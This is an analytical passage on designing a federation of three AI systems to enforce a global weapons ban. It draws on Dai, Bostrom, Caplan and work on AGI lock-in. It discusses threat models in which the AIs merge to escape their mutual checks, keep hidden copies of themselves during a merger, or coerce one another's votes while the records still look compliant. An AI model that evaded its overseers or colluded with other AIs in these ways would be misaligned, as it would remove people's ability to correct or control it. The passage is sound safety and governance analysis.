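A 60–40 mixture of two goals is harder to specify than it sounds, because weighting the goals 60–40 doesn't necessarily divide resources 60–40. Suppose A and B want the same resource for different projects, and A's project gets a share *a* while B's gets a share *b*, with *a* + *b* = 1. An AI that maximises 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* scores 0.52 if it divides the resource 60–40, but 0.6 if it gives everything to A's project, so it would leave B with nothing.

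B would therefore need a different formula. The two could hold a lottery that gives all the weight to A's goal with 60 per cent probability and to B's goal otherwise. Or they could have the new AI maximise *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4, which is greatest when *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4.

### What a merger would have to verify

Bargains of this kind are worthless without some way to enforce them. Suppose A would win a war against B 90 per cent of the time. To avoid the damage, they agree to roll a ten-sided die, and B keeps its independence if the die lands on ten. If nothing binds A, it can attack anyway after losing the roll, so B's chance of surviving is 1 per cent. B would do better to fight at once, with a 10 per cent chance.

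A merger deals with this problem by removing the parties that might cheat. Dai pointed out that the parties would have to verify the new AI's goal only while building it, which seems easier than proving what an existing AI is running. But each would also need to know that the other had handed over everything and kept no copy of itself.

One suggested procedure is to build the new AI at a site that both parties can monitor, transfer resources to it gradually, and then shut down the originals. If they transfer 1 per cent at a time, neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. Hidden copies would still be a problem, because either AI might have copies on machines that the other doesn't know about.

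Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can change their own goals. A group of them could adopt one combined goal if a trusted third party checked that each had done so. He noted that this process might stop when two groups were left, because no third party would remain. In the model federation, C could supervise such an agreement between A and B, but no one could then supervise an agreement between that pair and C.

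Present AI systems can't do any of this. The argument for merger is simplest for AIs that store their goals as a separate formula. In a neural network, the goal may be mixed up with everything else, so two AIs might find no component that they could average. Proponents of merger reply that AIs with separable goals would coordinate better and outcompete the others, but this assumes that such AIs would be nearly as capable in other ways. Others expect the ability to coordinate to grow gradually, which might give people some warning.

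A forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work, might be unable to merge with AIs that are not corrigible or are corrigible in a different way. The builders could use this as a safeguard by making A, B and C answer to different people. But the post raises it as a problem, because corrigible AIs would be at a disadvantage if their rivals could merge and they could not.

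The same post doubts Robin Hanson's hope that robots will respect people's property if they use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Merged AIs would not need laws among themselves. They would not need the coordinating agreement either, since a single agent doesn't need a two-out-of-three vote. Even someone who denied that the federation was a singleton would have to call the merged AI one.

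AIs that can bind themselves to a merger might also be able to bind themselves to a threat. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could commit to producing things others regard as bad unless they receive more resources. If A could credibly threaten something B dreaded, it might turn a 60–40 bargain into an 80–20 one without becoming stronger.

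### Domination by one member

A member that grows fast enough doesn't need to collude or merge with anyone. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether the future will have one dominant AI or several, says it is natural to expect a single winner if the first power-seeking AI gains power quickly compared with the delay before the second one appears, but that this idea is not specific enough. Some simple assumptions make it more exact for three members.

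Suppose all three follow the same path and double in strength every year, but A starts earlier than B and C. With a lead of six months, A is always about 1.4 times as strong as each of the others, so together they can stop it. With a lead of 18 months, A is about 2.8 times as strong as each and can defeat both at once. A needs a lead of more than one doubling time to do this, so if their strength doubled every month, a little over a month would be enough.

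Building all the members at the same time would not be enough to prevent this. If they start equal, but A grows by 10 per cent a month while B and C grow by 5 per cent, A will be stronger than the other two combined after about 15 months. The growth rates might differ because A's builder had found cheaper electricity.

B and C could act against A before then, but they might not. Together, the second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful one, yet they don't normally ally to do so. B and C might also each hope to get better terms by joining A early. B could then vote with A in every case because it feared what A would do otherwise, and the federation's records would still show the two votes that the agreement requires.

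The drafters could limit each member's share of the world's computing power, but a member with better methods could still become more capable than the others. A limit on training runs would have the same weakness.

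## What is lost when nothing stands outside the federation

If A, B and C collude, merge or faithfully enforce a bad agreement, their checks on one another no longer protect anybody, and any correction has to come from outside. Bostrom counts having nothing outside the singleton among the main risks of creating one. A state can turn bad too, but other states limit how much harm it does and how long the harm lasts.

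Bostrom describes five protections that operate when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, or they may invade or otherwise intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Foreign science and technology may eventually reach it, and the sight of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. He says these protections would not operate in a bad singleton.

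### The five protections in the two variants

Suppose the drafters, worried about engineered pathogens, put every engineered microbe on the list of forbidden weapons. Most of the world's insulin comes from engineered bacteria and yeast, so A, B and C close the factories that make it.

A single state with this ban would soon fall behind its neighbours in medicine, but under a federation every state has the same ban, so none falls behind. States still compete over whatever the blocking federation leaves alone, such as taxes and schools, so a government that ruins its economy will lose ground. The governing federation could end that competition as well. If two members taxed every successful country until it was no richer than the rest, it would be hard to tell which policies had worked.

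Outside intervention would remain possible only between states. Vietnam's army ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979, and a state could still do something similar under the blocking federation, which has no authority over ordinary armies. Under the governing federation, two members could redraw the border afterwards and give the old rulers their land back. If the members are as powerful as their task requires, no army could reopen the insulin factories under either federation.

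Emigration has the same limit. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. Under the blocking federation, someone can still leave a country with bad schools, but moving does not help a diabetic harmed by what the federation blocks. A tax that the governing federation imposed everywhere would be just as hard to escape.

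Foreign technology can rescue a stagnant state only if somebody abroad has developed it. The blocking federation doesn't restrict most of science, but nobody anywhere could improve on the forbidden microbes. The governing federation could also tax a whole field of research out of existence.

The example of better societies might outlast the other protections, because people would remember when insulin was available. But they could not remember a treatment that the list had ruled out before anyone invented it. And if the federation made all countries alike, there would be no working alternative to copy.

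The blocking federation therefore keeps all five protections against governments' mistakes but loses nearly all of them against its own. That may be acceptable while the list is short. The governing federation can weaken the protections against both kinds of mistake.

### Caplan's argument about totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the loss of outsiders would matter most if a world government became a tyranny. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, and whether this was luck.

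Caplan concludes that these totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The weak point was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan argues that these new leaders had lost faith in the system. Economic failure does not explain the changes, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. In Caplan's view, the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

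A regime can hide this comparison by cutting itself off, as communist Albania did. But it then misses out on foreign ideas, and may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, because its leaders would see no better society and have no rival to fear.

Three powers might be no better than one. Caplan argues that the world of George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight a perpetual war, would also be more stable than the real twentieth century, since each elite would see the same misery abroad. The threat to a tyranny is a neighbour whose people live differently. A, B and C would not provide such a neighbour if they all enforced the same agreement, however independent their hardware was.

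Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if it drops to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. The 0.1 per cent is also low almost by definition, because a totalitarian world government could hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are now.

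Caplan's 25 per cent figure is more informative about his view, because he expects any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom had suggested to him that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that such a government might itself decay, and that nobody would then be outside it to act as a safety valve.

The blocking federation does not reduce the number of countries, so it should worry Caplan much less than the governing one, provided that nobody extends its powers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* tempers his argument by pointing out that a stable totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. But anyone who captured a governing federation would already have that dominance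 and most of the means to do the rest.

Capture could also make the federation worse at what it was built to do. Caplan observes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government. This warning applies to the people most likely to build a federation, because they are the ones who fear a catastrophe.

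### How AI could make an institution last

Succession would be much less of a problem for an institution run by AI. Caplan supposes that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition, and an AI system does not age. Such an institution could lead to lock-in, where nobody can change certain values or institutions for a very long time. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, or even trillions.

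A written constitution can survive for centuries, but the officials who interpret it die and their successors read it differently. With AGI, the founders could preserve an AI system that judged new cases as they would have, and later officials could consult it whenever a dispute arose.

Keeping many copies could protect the stored values. If one copy picks up an error, comparing it with the others reveals the difference, and the majority version can replace it. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong in any year, and the institution repairs all the copies at the end of the year. A majority would then go wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 80 million years with nine. Fires and wars could destroy several copies together, which is a reason to store them far apart.

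Finnveden and colleagues think that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt an institution with this kind of stability. Intelligent action is a large exception in a world of rival powers, since one of them might attack. If nothing stands outside the federation, only its members and the people who control amendments could interrupt it through intelligent action.

Preserving values is also easier than applying them. A 300-year-old copy of A might have no settled view on an invention its builders never imagined. And if the builders had failed to give A the values they intended, the copies would preserve the wrong ones. The argument shows that lock-in may be feasible, not that anyone will choose it or that the first attempt will work.

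Members that check one another could preserve a mistaken agreement in the same way. Suppose C realises that the ban on engineered microbes is killing diabetics, and stops reporting insulin factories. A and B, which audit C for departures from its purpose, treat this as one and restore C from an earlier copy. C then goes back to closing factories.

A lone system could drop the ban as soon as it saw the mistake. In the federation, a second member would also have to see it before the others restored the first. The others would outvote a single member whether it had found a real problem with the rule or had itself gone wrong.

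The builders could reduce this danger by telling auditors to distinguish breaking a rule from arguing against it. C would still enforce the ban, but it could publish its evidence about the diabetics and ask for an amendment. This would work as long as the people who control the amendment rule were free to listen and wanted to.

### The vulnerable world reply

Caplan wants some part of the world to remain outside any central power, but people in an uncontrolled territory might destroy civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb with only glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could have kept the method secret for long or removed all the materials, and some people would have used it.

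His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

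Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. A country of ten million people would then contain at least ten of them. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, even a single country without effective controls would be unacceptable. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is admirably governed in every other way.

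Anyone who wants to leave a territory outside the federation as a safety valve faces a serious problem. A territory strong enough to overthrow A, B and C could also build any weapon on the list. A weaker one could still take in refugees and show people another way to live, but it might also shelter someone with a pathogen.

Suppose, for illustration, that the federation has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and that a territory beyond its reach would have an even chance of bringing the tyranny down. The territory then lowers the risk of lasting tyranny from 5 to 2.5 per cent. But the territory might itself devastate civilisation. If that would be as bad as lasting tyranny, the territory is worth keeping only if the chance of it is below 2.5 per cent. Civilisation might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, however, and if lasting tyranny is four times as bad, the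 territory is worth keeping at any risk below 10 per cent.

Bostrom says that global governance could itself create a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or special interest might capture a world government and never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He deliberately leaves most such drawbacks out of his paper and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks overall.

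His argument also supports only limited powers. It covers activities that a very large majority strongly opposes and disputes that would devastate civilisation if nobody resolved them, but not getting states to cooperate on other matters. So it supports something like the blocking federation, and gives little support to one that also taxes people and moves borders.

However, a federation with narrow legal powers might still have to watch everybody. If people could build a terrible weapon in a kitchen, A, B and C would need to monitor private homes. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output. A government that got hold of these recordings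 could use them against its critics, even if the federation had no authority over speech.

States could build such a system in advance and leave most of it switched off until a dangerous discovery appeared. Bostrom considers this because there might be only hours or days of warning. He concedes that even a system on standby could make oppression more likely. Narrower measures would restrict freedom less. For example, states could require checks on laboratory staff or allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order. These measures would help against some biological weapons but not against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

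### Expiry dates, exit and internal diversity

An expiry date would force people to reconsider the agreement. If the agreement lapsed after 20 years unless the parties renewed it, a mistake like the ban on insulin could not continue through neglect alone.

But everyone would know when the protection might end, and a weapon builder could wait until then. The members would also have less reason to keep the agreement in its last months if nobody could punish a breach afterwards. To enforce the expiry date, somebody would need a way to switch off A, B and C if they chose to carry on, and an enemy might also use it.

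The drafters could make individual bans expire instead of the whole agreement. But a ban could lapse by mistake at a renewal because the parties are quarrelling about something else. If there are 50 bans and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of lapsing this way, the chance that at least one lapses is about 39 per cent. A safer design would let broad or doubtful bans expire, such as a ban on all engineered microbes, and keep bans on weapons that everybody agrees are deadly until somebody deliberately removes them.

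A right to leave would restore some outside pressure, but the danger depends on who leaves and which rules they escape. If a state can escape the ban on weapons, it becomes the uncontrolled territory that Bostrom fears. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state that could leave the federation's tax system but not its weapons inspections would be much less dangerous. Members and other states could also compare their own results with how that state fared outside the system.

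Letting people move between countries reduces protection even less, since the same weapons ban applies wherever they go. But the blocking federation could not guarantee this right, because it has no authority to make a government open its borders. Giving it that authority would help people escape bad governments, but would also make the federation more like the governing one.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. This could preserve emigration, the spread of technology and the example of better societies, though not intervention from outside. Caplan argues that competing governments have to treat people well to keep them, and that their different approaches show which policies work. The blocking federation would keep most of this diversity without special effort, because states keep control of everything except weapons. In the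 governing federation, the drafters would have to protect it by limiting what two members could tax or redraw.

A bad federation could abolish the diversity within it as soon as that diversity became inconvenient. Separate societies with their own police, courts and press would make this harder to do quietly, but they could not stop it by force unless they were strong enough to threaten the federation.

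Diversity could also help correct the list. The members might let one region make insulin from engineered microbes, under close inspection, while the ban continued elsewhere. Ten safe years would be good evidence that the ban was too broad. But a trial like this makes sense only if a failure would stay within the region. Nobody could test a ban on a highly contagious pathogen this way, because a single escape might spread worldwide.
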